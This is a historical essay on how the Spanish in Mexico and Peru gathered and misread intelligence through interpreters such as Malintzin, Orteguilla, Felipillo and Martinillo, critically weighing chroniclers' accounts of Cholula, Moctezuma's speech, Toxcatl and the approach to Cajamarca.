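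Some historians think the Tlaxcalans invented the plot or exaggerated it. They had a motive. In the American Historical Association's *Cortes Wants Cholulans to Destroy Idols*, Díaz says that after the massacre they kept gold, slaves, and the salt and cotton cloth that Moctezuma had denied them, even after returning many of their captives. The Tlaxcalan historian Muñoz Camargo gives revenge as the reason for the attack. In Fitch's *What Happened in Cholula* (2004), he says the Cholulans flayed the face and arms of a Tlaxcalan envoy, Patlahuatzin, and Cortés promised to avenge him. León-Portilla (2020), in *Los españoles se ponen en marcha*, suspects that the Tlaxcalans made up the envoy's story to excuse their part in the killing, since neither Cortés nor Díaz confirms it. Cortés would surely have told the king about a mutilated envoy if he had known of one. But Cortés says the Tlaxcalans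 begged him to stay away from Cholula, which makes a trick less likely, and his Cholulan witnesses supported their warnings. The best test would be a Cholulan account of the plot that had not passed through Cortés's camp, but none is known.

Las Casas thought the plot was a pretext, and Hassig considers the old woman's warning "most likely a fabrication" by Cortés. Hassig argues that Cortés's letter has almost nothing about Malintzin's role, and that the story grew decades later to justify him under Spanish law. Some details were added later, since the offer of marriage and the jewels come from Díaz. But Cortés had already written in 1520 that the woman told Malintzin, who told Aguilar. As Valdeón observes, he put this near the end, after the Tlaxcalans' warnings and the signs he had seen, and he would probably have given it more prominence if he had invented it as an excuse.

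Cortés certainly used the plot. In Fitch's *Moctezuma Asks Spaniards to Stay Put* (2004), he tells Moctezuma's envoys that the Cholulan leaders have blamed Moctezuma, whom he accuses of breaking his word. But he could have believed the story and still exploited it. He had also turned down most of the army that the Tlaxcalans offered him, which is odd if he was already planning a massacre. Evidence that he had decided on the killing before he heard the warning would settle the matter. Vázquez de Tapia's testimony comes closest, but it establishes only that one captain, by then hostile to Cortés, said that nobody had told him.

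The remaining possibility is that the Spaniards misread what they saw. Collis mentions historians who think that Cortés and his men, on edge after the fighting in Tlaxcala, deceived themselves. McCafferty, who leans towards a different theory, concedes that the Cholulans had good reason to build defences when Cortés was approaching with an army of their enemies. Families might have fled from the Tlaxcalans, and priests might have made sacrifices to ask their gods for protection. Moctezuma's order to withhold food would explain the hunger and the absent lords even if no ambush was planned. To tell whether the Cholulans were preparing a defence or an ambush, one would need to know when they dug the pits and what they meant to do if the Spaniards simply left.

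The evidence best fits the view that Cortés misread the situation, encouraged by the Tlaxcalans. They told him what to look for, he found enough of it to be afraid, and the answers to his questions repeated the story he already had. Some Cholulans may still have discussed an attack with Moctezuma's envoys. Cortés probably believed in the danger, but he could have tested it without a massacre because he was already holding the lords.

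### Malintzin and the charge of treachery

Valdeón finds that Malintzin's reputation as a traitor rests on the Cholula warning. McCafferty, drawing on the literary scholar Sandra Cypess, says that romantic writers after Mexico's independence portrayed it as the moment when she gave up her Indian identity for Cortés. Translation scholars have continued to repeat the story. Douglas Robinson wrote in 1996 that she overheard a woman talking about the ambush, and he called the massacre the turning point of the conquest. Philip Russell's 2010 history of Mexico has the opposite fault, since it attributes the warning to "an informer" and never mentions Malintzin.

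The evidence for Malintzin's warning consists largely of one sentence by Cortés, who does not name her, and Díaz's account of a private conversation he could not have understood. Valdeón notes another version, illustrated in the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, in which a priest tells two Tlaxcalans about the plot and they tell Malintzin. The Tlaxcalans had also given Cortés most of her news before he set out. She owed the Cholulans no loyalty, and the charge of betrayal depends on the plot being real. Anyone who thinks the massacre was unprovoked can accuse her only of helping to invent the plot.

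McCafferty comes close to that accusation, though he means it as a tribute to her power. He suggests that Malintzin belonged to the Olmeca-Xicalanca, a people who had once ruled Cholula, and that she directed Cortés's suspicions at their rivals in the city. His evidence is that the *Lienzo* shows her leading the attack, and that the Tlaxcalans in Muñoz Camargo's account wore plaited grass on their heads. The Nahuatl for grass is *malinalli*, so McCafferty thinks they were marking themselves as her warriors. Muñoz Camargo himself says the grass helped the Spaniards tell them from the Cholulans, and her name probably has nothing to do with grass. McCafferty also has to explain why the Tlaxcalans were already accusing Cholula before she got there.

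In 1980 the mayor of San Pedro Cholula declared that the massacre was a myth and that the Indians had merely caught a minor disease from some kindly Spaniards. A mural that went up in a municipal building in the town a few years later shows the Spaniards in dark colours, riding down the townspeople, while Malintzin looks on from one side in a shining white blouse.

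## Interpreting and intelligence inside Tenochtitlan

The Spaniards crossed the mountains from Cholula into the Valley of Mexico and entered Tenochtitlan along one of its causeways on 8 November 1519. Nearly a thousand nobles spent about an hour greeting Cortés one at a time, each touching the ground and kissing his own hand. Moctezuma then came out leaning on the arms of two lords, who held Cortés back when he stepped forward to touch Moctezuma. Cortés later told the king that Moctezuma had surrendered his empire in a speech of welcome that day.

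### Welcome or surrender

In the version that Cortés sent to Spain, Moctezuma settled the Spaniards in a palace, left, and returned with jewels and several thousand pieces of cotton cloth. He told Cortés that his people were not natives of the country. A great lord had led their ancestors there and then gone home. By the time he came back for them, they had married local women and built towns, and they refused to follow him or accept him as ruler. They had always expected his descendants to come and conquer them. Since Cortés came from where the sun rises and spoke of a great king, Moctezuma said he believed that this king was their "natural sovereign", and he promised to obey Cortés in the king's place.

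Moctezuma then spoke about his enemies, the Cempoalans and Tlaxcalans, who he knew had told Cortés that his palaces had golden walls and that he claimed to be a god. He opened his robes and pinched his arms to show that he was flesh and bone. This part sounds more like a real conversation, since he had good reason to answer such stories, although his words also resemble what the risen Christ tells his disciples in Luke's gospel. Cortés writes that in reply he tried to confirm Moctezuma's belief that Charles was the ruler his people had been expecting.

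Moctezuma's speech was very useful to Cortés. If Moctezuma had freely accepted Charles as his ruler, then the Mexica who drove the Spaniards out in 1520 were rebels, and Cortés could lawfully make war on them. Cortés wrote the speech down almost a year later, in a letter. At the start of that letter, he says he had lost all his papers, including the records of his dealings with the inhabitants. He also reminds the king that he had promised to take Moctezuma dead or alive or make him a subject of the Crown, and admits that he had promised more than he could do.

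The historian Lockhart translates the Nahuatl version in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 16*. In it, Moctezuma hangs flowers and gold necklaces on Cortés, then speaks to him in the street. He says Cortés has come to sit on his seat of authority, which Moctezuma and five earlier rulers have been keeping for him. He wishes one of them could see this day and insists he is not dreaming. He says the dead rulers had told of Cortés's coming, and tells him to enjoy his palace and rest. Malintzin interprets, and Cortés answers in "his babbling tongue" that Moctezuma has nothing to fear, without mentioning Charles.

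Polite Nahuatl often meant the reverse of what it said, so the Nahuatl speech is not necessarily a surrender, although its literal words suggest one even more clearly. A host could tell a guest that the house was the guest's, and a ruler could call himself a caretaker or, as Moctezuma does here, "your poor vassal". Nahua listeners would have known that the palace was still Moctezuma's, and would have heard a powerful man being gracious and perhaps showing how secure he was.

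Sahagún's own Spanish text in the Codex shows how translation could turn such phrases into stronger claims. In the Nahuatl, the dead rulers had said that Cortés would come to acquaint himself with his *altepetl*, or city-state. In the Spanish, they had said that he would come to rule these realms. Moctezuma invites Cortés to enjoy the palace in the Nahuatl, but in the Spanish he tells him to "take them", meaning all of Moctezuma's palaces. Not every change makes Moctezuma sound more submissive, since the Spanish leaves out the phrase "your poor vassal". Sahagún had studied Nahuatl for decades and could work at his desk, whereas Malintzin had to translate aloud at the meeting, probably still into Maya for Aguilar, who then had to find a Spanish word for a humble subject. The obvious one was *vasallo*, and Cortés would have taken it in its Spanish legal sense.

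Other Spanish versions preserve more of Moctezuma's courtesy as a host. Díaz del Castillo has him begin by saying how glad he is to have such valiant gentlemen in his house. In Gómara's account, excerpted in American Heritage's *The City Of The Living God*, Moctezuma tells Cortés that he is in his own house.

Courtesy does not explain the story of the lord who went away, however. Either Moctezuma said something like it, or the Nahua writers took the idea from the Spaniards they had lived among for a generation. Pastor (2018), in *En torno a la construcción y conservación del mito de la Conquista*, suspects borrowing throughout. She argues that later chroniclers, including men who had been there, repeated the selection of events in Cortés's letter, which was in print by 1522. His soldiers hoped for land, labour and gold, so they had an interest in a single version that the king would accept.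 She also thinks that the friars' informants had absorbed too much Christian teaching to be reliable witnesses to their parents' world. The Codex is therefore weak confirmation of the speech, but it is still useful evidence of how a Nahua ruler might have phrased a welcome.

### Restall's case against the surrender

The historian Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* that Montezuma's surrender never happened. According to a 2018 review in Shelf Awareness, his two main objections are that the traditional story depends on a self-serving letter and on a doubtful translation of Montezuma's speech. Restall also found that the story changed as it passed from Spanish into other languages, including German and French, though scholars who kept to the sources of their own field had assumed that it stayed the same. He told Publishers Weekly that many of the facts he checked "turned out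 to not really be facts", and that people had invented or spread them five centuries ago. According to Kirkus Reviews, his names for the errors include "Montezuma the Coward" and "the Meeting as Surrender".

Restall also has to explain why Moctezuma let the Spaniards in if he wasn't giving up his throne. Restall's answer, as the historian Marshall Eakin summarises it (2018, *Book Review*), is that Moctezuma made a monumental miscalculation. Restall suggests that Moctezuma was a collector and wanted the strangers where he could study them. Cortés does describe caged animals with three hundred keepers, and palaces that housed dwarfs and people who had been white from birth. But Moctezuma could have been a collector and still admitted the army for another reason, such as to keep it under guard.

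The best evidence for Restall's view is in Cortés's own letter. If Moctezuma had handed over his empire on 8 November, Cortés would have had little reason to seize him six days later. Nor would he have needed the second ceremony he describes, in which Moctezuma, by then a prisoner, called his lords together, repeated the story of the departed ruler and wept as he told them to obey Charles. Cortés had a notary and many Spaniards witness it. He says that every Spaniard who heard the speech felt pity, though almost none of them could have understood the words.

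Moctezuma probably made a long and humble speech of welcome, since the accounts agree on this, and Cortés presented it as a surrender. Cortés may have misunderstood the speech on the day. By October 1520, though, Malintzin had been with him for a year and a half, and he could have asked her what Moctezuma had meant. His remark about confirming Moctezuma in his belief also suggests that he knew he was embellishing what he had heard.

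### What the Spaniards learned in the palace

Cortés justified Moctezuma's arrest by citing the killing of some Spaniards near the coast. Moctezuma sent for the governor responsible, Qualpopoca, who arrived two or three weeks later with his sons and fifteen nobles. When Cortés asked whether he was Moctezuma's vassal, Qualpopoca asked what other lord he could have. The men denied that Moctezuma had ordered the killings, but when the Spaniards were about to burn them, they all said that he had. Cortés put Moctezuma in irons for part of that day because of this answer, which is weak evidence, since the men changed their story when facing death.

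Moctezuma went on governing from the Spanish quarters, and Cortés now had regular access to his household. Díaz says that Moctezuma asked for a Spanish page, a boy called Orteguilla who had already learned some Nahuatl, and grew fond of him. Moctezuma questioned him about Castile, and Orteguilla told the Spaniards what the Mexica captains said to their ruler. Because he knew both languages, Orteguilla could have checked Malintzin's translations, which nobody else in the company could do, but Díaz doesn't describe Cortés using him for that.

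Cortés asked first about gold. Moctezuma named four provinces and sent two of his men to each, and two Spaniards went with each pair. In Gómara's version, which the Nahua historian Chimalpahin copied and *Chimalpáhin y La conquista de México* (2019) reprints, they carried tokens from Moctezuma. One party travelled eighty leagues and saw three gold-bearing rivers. The samples were small, and Gómara thought the local people lacked the tools, the industry or the greed to get more. The Spaniards thought another province so good for farming that Cortés asked Moctezuma to have an estate laid out there for the king. Within two months it had four houses, two thousand cacao trees and a pond of five hundred geese.

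The journeys also showed the Spaniards where Moctezuma's power ended. In a mountain province that Cortés calls Tenis, the people spoke a different language and fought with spears up to thirty palms long. Their ruler was willing to admit the Spaniards but not the Mexica, who were his enemies. The Mexica guides said that he meant to kill the Spaniards once they were alone. The Spaniards hesitated, but went in without the guides and were welcomed. The ruler showed them seven or eight mines and sent envoys to offer himself as a vassal. Moctezuma's subjects had earlier given Cortés a similar warning about the Tlaxcalans, who did attack him.

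Cortés also wanted a harbour. Moctezuma said he did not know of one but would have a chart made, and the next day his people brought a cloth painting of the whole coast, with its rivers and bays. The painters can hardly have surveyed it overnight, so they must have worked from older records or good memories. The chart showed one river with a much wider mouth than the rest. Ten Spaniards, some of them pilots, followed the coast with Moctezuma's guides for more than sixty leagues, taking soundings from canoes, and found that this river, in Coatzacoalcos, was the only one that ships could enter. It was two and a half fathoms deep at the entrance and five or six for twelve leagues upstream.

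Moctezuma's painted map of the coast was the most reliable intelligence the Spaniards gathered in Mexico, because they could read it without an interpreter and check it with a lead line. The lord of Coatzacoalcos, an enemy of the Mexica who kept them out of his territory, offered Cortés a yearly tribute, and Cortés sent 150 men to build a town there. Malintzin came from the same region, but Cortés doesn't say whether he had asked her about it.

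Because Cortés held Moctezuma, he could also use Moctezuma's interpreters. Some of them knew the language of Pánuco, far up the Gulf coast, where another Spanish expedition had been trading. Cortés questioned them, then sent them there with a captive from the region. The lord of Pánuco replied with presents and an offer of friendship.

Cortés learned that every province paid tribute in its own products and that officials recorded what each owed in painted figures on paper. The lords' eldest sons lived at Moctezuma's court. After the second submission, Cortés used this system himself. Spaniards travelled out in twos and fives with Moctezuma's men to demand gold from the lords, and the king's fifth of what they melted down came to more than 32,400 pesos. Cortés still did not know some ordinary things about Tenochtitlan, and could not tell the king whether the toll on food entering it went to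 Moctezuma or to the city.

### Cacama and the first warnings

Cacama, a relative of Moctezuma, ruled Texcoco, across the lake. After Moctezuma's arrest he ignored every summons, and told Moctezuma's messengers that if the Spaniards wanted anything they could come to his country and see what he was. Cortés heard that Cacama had a large force ready and asked Moctezuma what to do. Moctezuma advised against war because Cacama was strong. Some of Cacama's leading men lived in Tenochtitlan at Moctezuma's expense, and at his urging they invited Cacama to a meeting in a house built over the water, seized him, and took him across the lake by canoe before his attendants noticed. Cortés put him in irons and chose another lord for Texcoco.

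Cacama's capture depended on Moctezuma, who knew which of Cacama's men would betray him and had the authority to send them. Malintzin's skill and Spanish spying could not have achieved it without him. Moctezuma may have wanted to avoid a battle in the valley, or to be rid of a man who was showing the nobles how to resist. Cortés presents his help as proof of loyalty to the Crown. Cortés's best source on the Mexica opposition was now a prisoner whom that opposition despised. According to the Florentine Codex, the nobles who had gone with Moctezuma to meet the Spaniards hid when Cortés took him captive, and "abandoned him in anger".

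Cortés received several warnings. When he threw the principal idols down the steps of the great temple and put up images of the Virgin and saints, Moctezuma and others told him that the people would rise if the news spread. Cortés assured the Spanish king that Moctezuma had then helped him with apparent pleasure and that human sacrifice had stopped. In Díaz's account, Orteguilla later reported that Moctezuma was sad and restless, and that priests and captains had been talking to him in secret, too quietly for the boy to follow. Moctezuma then told Cortés directly that the gods had ordered war and that the Spaniards must leave before the Mexica killed them. Cortés replied that he had no ships and needed time to build some.

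Cortés saw that the Mexica could trap him by removing the bridges, so soon after his arrival he built four brigantines on the lake, big enough to carry three hundred men and the horses ashore. The Mexica burned all four during the revolt.

In May 1520 people from the coast told Cortés that eighteen ships had arrived. His own messengers failed to return, but after a fortnight other subjects of Moctezuma brought a painted report of eighty horses, eight hundred men and ten or twelve cannon. A priest whom Cortés's men had captured from the newcomers gave the same numbers of men and horses. Pánfilo de Narváez had brought the fleet from Cuba with Velázquez's orders to take over the country. Moctezuma's subjects had informed Cortés better than his own scouts had, but they had made the paintings for Moctezuma, who was living in Cortés's quarters and using the news for his own purposes. Cortés was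 already on the road to the coast when one of his own priests told him that Moctezuma and Narváez had exchanged messages and presents, and that Narváez had promised to set Moctezuma free. A chapter heading in Project Gutenberg's Spanish text of Díaz adds that Moctezuma sent gold and cloth.

### The killing at Toxcatl

Cortés left Pedro de Alvarado in command in Tenochtitlan. The Mexica were preparing Toxcatl, the feast of their patron god Huitzilopochtli, and Noticonquista's *La matanza de Toxcatl* says they had Alvarado's consent. When the crowd gathered in the temple courtyard to sing and dance, the Spaniards went in and killed them. Smarthistory's *Competing Histories* explains that the Spaniards claimed the festival was cover for a rebellion, while the Nahuatl accounts describe treachery and mass murder.

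According to Mexico News Daily's *Pedro de Alvarado*, the Tlaxcalans in the garrison feared that the Mexica would attack them during the feast. The best translators had gone with Cortés, while Alvarado had Francisco, the Nahuatl speaker whom Grijalva had carried off in 1518 and who was still answering questions by signs a year before the feast.

The evidence about the questioning comes from later legal proceedings, and the witnesses disagree. Juan Álvarez, a witness against Cortés, described the torture of two men who were impersonating gods in the festival. In the extract given by the historian Olivier (2020), the men said that the Mexica were going to sacrifice them, that they were glad to be going to their gods, and that the attack would come when the feast was over. Their claim about the sacrifice is credible, because the Mexica did sacrifice people who had represented gods at Toxcatl,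 but they may have mentioned an attack because their torturers wanted to hear about one.

Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who had also denied that there was a plot at Cholula, testified at Alvarado's trial in 1529. INEHRM (2019), a Mexican government history institute, has reissued the trial record in facsimile from an 1847 edition. Vázquez de Tapia said that Alvarado's men tortured several captives, including two boys related to Moctezuma, and that the captives confessed whatever the Spaniards wanted. He blamed the confessions on the torture and on the interpreter, Francisco, who said what the Spaniards wanted him to say. When they asked Francisco whether the captives were saying that the Mexica would make war in ten days, he answered only, "Yes, sir."

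Vázquez de Tapia was testifying nine years later against a man on trial, so he may have made the exchange sound sharper than it was. His account is still believable, because Francisco's Spanish was poor and a frightened man can easily say yes to a leading question. If it happened as he described, the captives may never have mentioned a war. At Cholula the Spaniards had also started from Tlaxcalan warnings and asked leading questions, but Cortés had had two competent interpreters. In Díaz's version, Alvarado told Cortés that he had heard of the plot from a priest and two nobles, among others. Cortés was furious and called the attack a great mistake. Cortés's letter to the king doesn't mention the killing.

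Some of the Mexica may well have been planning to attack. Cortés says he learned afterwards that they had decided to destroy the garrison while he and Narváez fought each other. But he heard this from people he was about to fight or had just defeated, and the claim let him blame the loss of the city on Narváez. In the testimony that Olivier quotes, Alvarado came back wounded from the temple and told Moctezuma to look at what his vassals had done. Moctezuma replied that they would not have done it if Alvarado had not started it, and that Alvarado had ruined them both.

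Cortés had learned a good deal at court about how Moctezuma ruled, but very little about the people who had stopped obeying him. The resistance met where Orteguilla could not hear it, and Moctezuma had no reason to report everything he knew. The warnings that did reach Cortés came months before anything happened, and he had got used to Moctezuma calming the city each time. No informant at court could have predicted what Alvarado would do. Alvarado was the one man in Tenochtitlan who could have prevented that day's violence by not attacking, and he had the worst interpreter.

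After defeating Narváez, Cortés heard that the Mexica were besieging the garrison. On his way back, a messenger from Moctezuma met him at Texcoco and said that Moctezuma had not consented to the fighting and would obey as before. Cortés answered that he knew of Moctezuma's friendly feelings. He entered the city on 24 June with a much larger force. The streets were almost empty, which he disliked, but he supposed that the people were frightened and would settle down now that he was back. The next morning he sent a man to Vera Cruz to report that the city was quiet. The man came back within half an hour, covered in bruises and shouting that the whole city was in arms and had raised the bridges.

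## Felipillo, Martinillo and the road to Cajamarca

Pizarro began collecting interpreters six years before he met Atahualpa. In 1526, on his second voyage down the Pacific coast from Panama, he waited at the San Juan river, in present-day Colombia, while his pilot Bartolomé Ruiz explored farther south. Off the coast of what is now Ecuador, Ruiz met a trading raft carrying silver mirrors and vases, and cotton and woollen cloth. Some of the people aboard came from the Inca port of Tumbes. Ruiz kept six of them so that they could learn Spanish, according to Pizarro's secretary Xerez, whose account opens *Reports on the Discovery of Peru* (1970), by Xeres, Astete and colleagues. Navarro Gala notes in *Don Martín Pizarro, intérprete, encomendero y espía* (2025) that other sources say there were three. She thinks the captives learned their first Spanish on the island of Gorgona, where they were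 stranded with Pizarro's men and told the Spaniards about the riches of the Inca empire.

Pizarro reached Tumbes himself about two years later and left with more boys. Kurz, in *The Interpreter Felipillo and His Role in the Trial*, counts three, including Felipillo. The chroniclers disagree about how he got them. Cieza de León says that people on the coast gave Pizarro two boys, whom the Spaniards called Felipe and Martín, and that he received a third, Juan, at Puerto Viejo. Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala, an Andean writer of the early seventeenth century, says that the Spaniards stole Felipe.

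Pizarro also tried leaving a Spaniard behind. Alonso de Molina agreed to stay at Tumbes until the next expedition, and could have interpreted for Pizarro as Aguilar had for Cortés, but he died before it arrived. Another soldier, Pedro Alcón, fell in love with a woman on the coast and refused to come back aboard. Ruiz knocked him down with an oar and put him in irons.

Pizarro then went to Spain for a royal contract, which he obtained in July 1529, and took some of the captives with him. Plötz (2016), in *El intérprete Felipillo entre incas y conquistadores*, says Felipillo was among them but calls this stay one of the great gaps in the research. Navarro Gala finds documents only for two others, Francisquillo and Fernandillo. The party sailed back in January 1530 and left Panama for Peru a year later. By the time Pizarro reached Cajamarca, the boys from the 1528 voyage had lived among Spaniards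 for about four years, twice as long as Melchorejo had when he deserted Cortés.

### Felipillo

Garcilaso claims that Felipillo came from the island of Puná, but there are at least two other versions. Navarro Gala gives his birthplace as Tumbes and his age in 1528 as twenty-two, which would make him a grown man despite the diminutive. Guaman Poma calls him a "Guancabilca", probably meaning the Huancavilca, a people of the Ecuadorian coast opposite Puná. Plötz takes the word to mean Huancavelica, in the distant southern highlands, and cannot explain it. If Guaman Poma did mean the Huancavilca, all three versions put Felipillo's home around the Gulf of Guayaquil, at the edge of the Inca empire, where people had learned Quechua from their conquerors.

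Clements Markham, the Victorian editor of Xerez, wrote that Felipillo and Martinillo spoke "execrable Spanish and worse Quichua". This judgement seems to go back to Garcilaso, who compared the interpreters' Spanish to that of raw recruits. In a passage quoted in Coca Vargas's *Comunicación e interpretación en los Comentarios reales (1609)* (2022), Garcilaso also says that the Spaniards could not do without Felipillo, though he was clumsy in both languages. Garcilaso was not yet born when Felipillo interpreted at Cajamarca. Plötz finds that the other chroniclers generally thought the interpreters made themselves understood, and that some mention their fluent Spanish. Most of those chroniclers could not judge Felipillo's Quechua. Plötz names two who knew the language, Cieza and Juan de Betanzos. Betanzos compiled a small Quechua–Spanish dictionary. Both men accused Felipillo of intrigue but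 did not criticise his translating, though they too relied on witnesses for their accounts of the events.

Felipillo's loyalties are also uncertain. The coastal peoples between Atacames and Piura had little reason to like the Incas, but Plötz warns against concluding that the interpreters supported Huáscar, Atahualpa's brother and rival. The interpreters also lived with the Spaniards from the day of their capture and depended on them.

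### Martinillo

More documents survive about Martinillo, later don Martín Pizarro. He was a Tallán, from the coast around Piura, and a nephew of Maizavilca, the curaca of Poechos. Navarro Gala thinks his first language was Sec and his second Quechua. She believes Maizavilca handed the boy, then about fourteen, to the Spaniards in 1532 after a clash with them. She thinks the Martinillo of 1528 was someone else.

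There was probably only one Martinillo. In October 1537 the queen wrote that don Martín had become a Christian some eight years earlier, and had gone with Pizarro "the first time" and returned with him. She was summarising his petition, and he had a motive to exaggerate his service. But Pizarro, who had written in support of the petition, knew when they had met, and Cieza also puts a Martín on the earlier voyage. A boy who joined the Spaniards at Poechos in May 1532 would also have had only six months to learn Spanish before Cajamarca.

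Martinillo gained more from the conquest than any other interpreter in Peru. He took Pizarro's surname, wore Spanish clothes, rode with his own arms and horses, and married a Spanish woman, Luisa de Medina. A conquistador testified that Martinillo used to go ahead of the army with about three hundred Indians to explore the country and persuade people to submit. Pizarro asked the Crown to knight him, which apparently never happened, but Martinillo did receive two encomiendas north of Lima. He had a house near the main square, with a Spanish servant and an enslaved African woman. Coggle's *7 myths of the spanish conquest 2*, an unsigned set of online notes, adds that Pizarro cheated him of his share of the treasure of Cajamarca.

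When the conquerors fell out, Felipillo sided with Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro, and Martinillo stayed with the Pizarros. In about 1543 Martinillo travelled secretly to Spain with a message for Hernando Pizarro, who was in prison there, and came home disguised as a priest's slave on the ship carrying the new viceroy. In 1547, during Gonzalo Pizarro's revolt against the Crown, he ran a spying operation from his encomienda at Guarmey, using servants he had trained himself. By pretending to supply the royal fleet, he captured a friar who was travelling with it. After Gonzalo's defeat the victors sentenced Martinillo to two hundred lashes, the loss of all his property and exile. He died on the way to Spain or soon after landing in Seville, apparently from the flogging.

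Nearly twenty years later his daughter Francisca petitioned the king for compensation, saying her father had left his family willingly because he was so fond of the Spaniards. Her claim is poor evidence of what a captured boy felt, since she was four when he died and stood to gain from the petition. She also argued that he could not have known he was committing treason, because he had grown up in the Pizarros' house and had always seen people obey them.

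### First warnings at Puná and Tumbes

On the island of Puná, where Pizarro waited out the rains before crossing to Tumbes, the interpreters told him that the chief had been gathering warriors and making weapons for days. Plötz reports Cieza's version, in which they warned that the chief meant to sink the rafts carrying the Spaniards, and Pizarro at first called them alarmists. Xerez says the Spaniards also saw armed men in the chief's house. Pizarro seized the chief and three of his sons and attacked. After nearly three weeks of raids, the chief blamed three of his leading men, and Pizarro had them burned or beheaded.

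The people of Puná and Tumbes were at war. If Felipillo came from Tumbes, he was denouncing his own people's enemies, much as the Tlaxcalans had denounced Cholula, but if he came from Puná, he was informing on his neighbours. There were armed men in either case, but islanders with a foreign army living among them might have armed to defend themselves.

Pizarro's knowledge of Tumbes was four years out of date. He had freed townspeople held captive on Puná and expected the people of Tumbes to be grateful, but they killed three Spaniards who were crossing on a raft with the baggage. He found the town in ruins, which the inhabitants blamed on an epidemic and the war with Puná. The interpreters had been away for most of those four years and could not have told him about the town's condition.

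### News of the war between the brothers

The Inca civil war was almost over by the time Pizarro heard much about it. The Inca ruler Huayna Capac had died in the late 1520s. His son Huáscar ruled from Cuzco, while another son, Atahualpa, held Quito and the experienced northern army. The two brothers went to war, and in 1532 Atahualpa's generals took Cuzco and captured Huáscar.

Pizarro founded the town of San Miguel on the coast that summer. There he learned that Atahualpa was at Cajamarca, ten or twelve days away, and had conquered lands far from his birthplace. The local people were so afraid of Atahualpa that they preferred his rule to the Spaniards', and said that a small part of his army could kill all the Christians. They had reason to fear the Spaniards too, since Pizarro had recently burned the curaca of Almotaxe and several other men for an alleged conspiracy. According to Xerez,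 Pizarro reasoned that once he had defeated Atahualpa, everyone else would quickly submit, though Xerez wrote after the capture and hindsight may have shaped his account.

Pizarro left San Miguel on 24 September, and after some men turned back he had 62 horsemen and 102 foot soldiers. At each stop he asked the local lords about the road and about Atahualpa. A curaca called Pabor said that Huayna Capac had destroyed twenty of his villages and that some of Atahualpa's troops were waiting for the Spaniards at Cajas, in the mountains. Pabor had a grievance against the Incas in general and stood to gain if the Spaniards and the garrison fought each other.

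Pizarro sent Hernando de Soto to Cajas with horsemen and foot soldiers. On the way, Soto captured and questioned some of the town's scouts. He found signs that soldiers had been there and left. The lord of the town, who collected tribute for Atahualpa, told him that Atahualpa had rebelled and taken the district from his brother a year earlier. The lord complained that Atahualpa demanded sons and daughters as well as goods, as the Totonacs had complained to Cortés about Moctezuma. He also described a hall in Cuzco with a silver-plated floor, where the dead Huayna Capac lay.

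Soto could check part of this himself. Men were hanging by their feet at the entrance to Cajas, and the lord said Atahualpa had executed them because one had entered the house where women wove cloth for his army. Soto saw the women at work. At Cajas and nearby Huancabamba he found storehouses full of shoes, salt and food for the troops, and a road wide enough for six horsemen abreast. The stores and road were firm evidence that Atahualpa could feed and move a large army.

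The Spaniards understood Inca politics much less well. Xerez calls Huayna Capac "old Cuzco" and Huáscar "the Cuzco", because he mistook the capital's name for its ruler's. Markham thought Xerez had never heard the word Inca.

### Torture and numbers

In late October Hernando Pizarro, Francisco's brother, swam a flooded river with a few men to secure the far bank. He asked the people there whether Atahualpa meant peace or war. Xerez says they were all too afraid of Atahualpa to tell the truth until the Spaniards took one man aside and tortured him. The man said that Atahualpa meant to kill the Christians and had divided his army into three parts, one at the foot of the mountains, one on the summit and one at Cajamarca.

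Two weeks later the Spaniards climbed the pass, which a few men could have held against an army, and found it undefended. The troops may have moved in the meantime, or the tortured man may have said whatever would stop the pain. Markham notes that Hernando Pizarro mentions using torture three times in a letter, and that he got lies each time.

Francisco Pizarro got better information by simply questioning a local lord, who said Atahualpa was at Huamachuco, beyond Cajamarca, with 50,000 men. Pizarro thought the lord had miscounted, so the lord explained how his people counted from ten to a hundred, from ten hundreds to a thousand, and then to five tens of thousands. The explanation ruled out a mistranslated numeral, but the lord could still have exaggerated. He said that Atahualpa had killed four thousand of the lord's five thousand people and given six hundred women and six hundred boys to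 his soldiers, so the lord had a strong motive to make Atahualpa sound dangerous.

On the climb, Pizarro had an officer question two villagers separately, as Cortés had done with the Tlaxcalan spies. They said Atahualpa had reached Cajamarca three days earlier with a large force, and that they had always heard he wanted peace with the Christians. The next day Atahualpa's envoys said he had been there five days. Pizarro's informants roughly agreed on where Atahualpa was but contradicted each other about his intentions, which most of them could not have known.

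### The envoys

Soto had come back from Cajas with a messenger from Atahualpa. The messenger brought two stone drinking vessels shaped like fortresses and two loads of dried geese, to be ground up and used for fumigation. He said that Atahualpa wanted to be Pizarro's friend and was waiting for him peacefully. Pizarro answered that he would help Atahualpa in his war, and he later repeated the offer. He thus first used the news of the civil war to seek the winner's friendship.

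Later envoys brought ten llamas and told Pizarro about the war. They said Huáscar had attacked Atahualpa even though Atahualpa only wanted to keep his inheritance, the reverse of what the lord of Cajas had told Soto. They also said Atahualpa had only a few soldiers with him. Pizarro privately thought they were trying to impress him with their master's power, and replied that the emperor had many servants greater than Atahualpa.

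The first messenger reappeared in the mountains with gold cups and a longer speech. When Pizarro asked the interpreters what he had said, they answered that he had repeated his earlier message and added many arguments about Atahualpa's greatness. Pizarro therefore received a summary of the one speech that might have shown him how a high-ranking Inca viewed the situation. Garcilaso identifies the messenger as Titu Atauchi, Atahualpa's brother, and mentions no interpreter at his first meeting with Pizarro. Coca Vargas argues that Garcilaso left interpreters out where he wanted to show the two sides understanding each other.

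Before leaving the coast, Pizarro had asked a nobleman from the San Miguel district to spy on Cajamarca. The man refused to spy but agreed to go as a messenger, and sent one of his companions back with word that there were no soldiers on the road. He rejoined Pizarro while Atahualpa's messenger was in the camp, rushed at the messenger and pulled him by the ears until Pizarro stopped him.

The nobleman called the messenger a liar. He said that Cajamarca was empty and that Atahualpa was camped outside it with a large army ready for war. Atahualpa's people had refused to feed him unless he traded something for the food, and had spared his life only because their envoys were with Pizarro. They told him that Atahualpa was fasting and could not see him. The messenger replied that Atahualpa had emptied the town to make room for the Spaniards and always camped in the field during a war. Pizarro rebuked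 the nobleman in public but secretly believed him. The nobleman was probably right about the army, but the messenger's explanations were possible too. The interpreters may also have translated the nobleman better, because he came from the coast where Martinillo grew up. They could probably speak to him in his own language, but had to follow the messenger in Quechua.

The nobleman also reported a conversation with Atahualpa's uncle, who had asked him what sort of people the Christians were and what weapons they carried. He told the uncle that their horses ran like the wind and killed people with their feet and mouths, that their swords could cut a man in two, and that some of them shot fire. The uncle's people said that the Christians were few, that their horses carried no weapons, and that they had only two of the "shots of fire". Markham likewise says that Pizarro had two small cannon.

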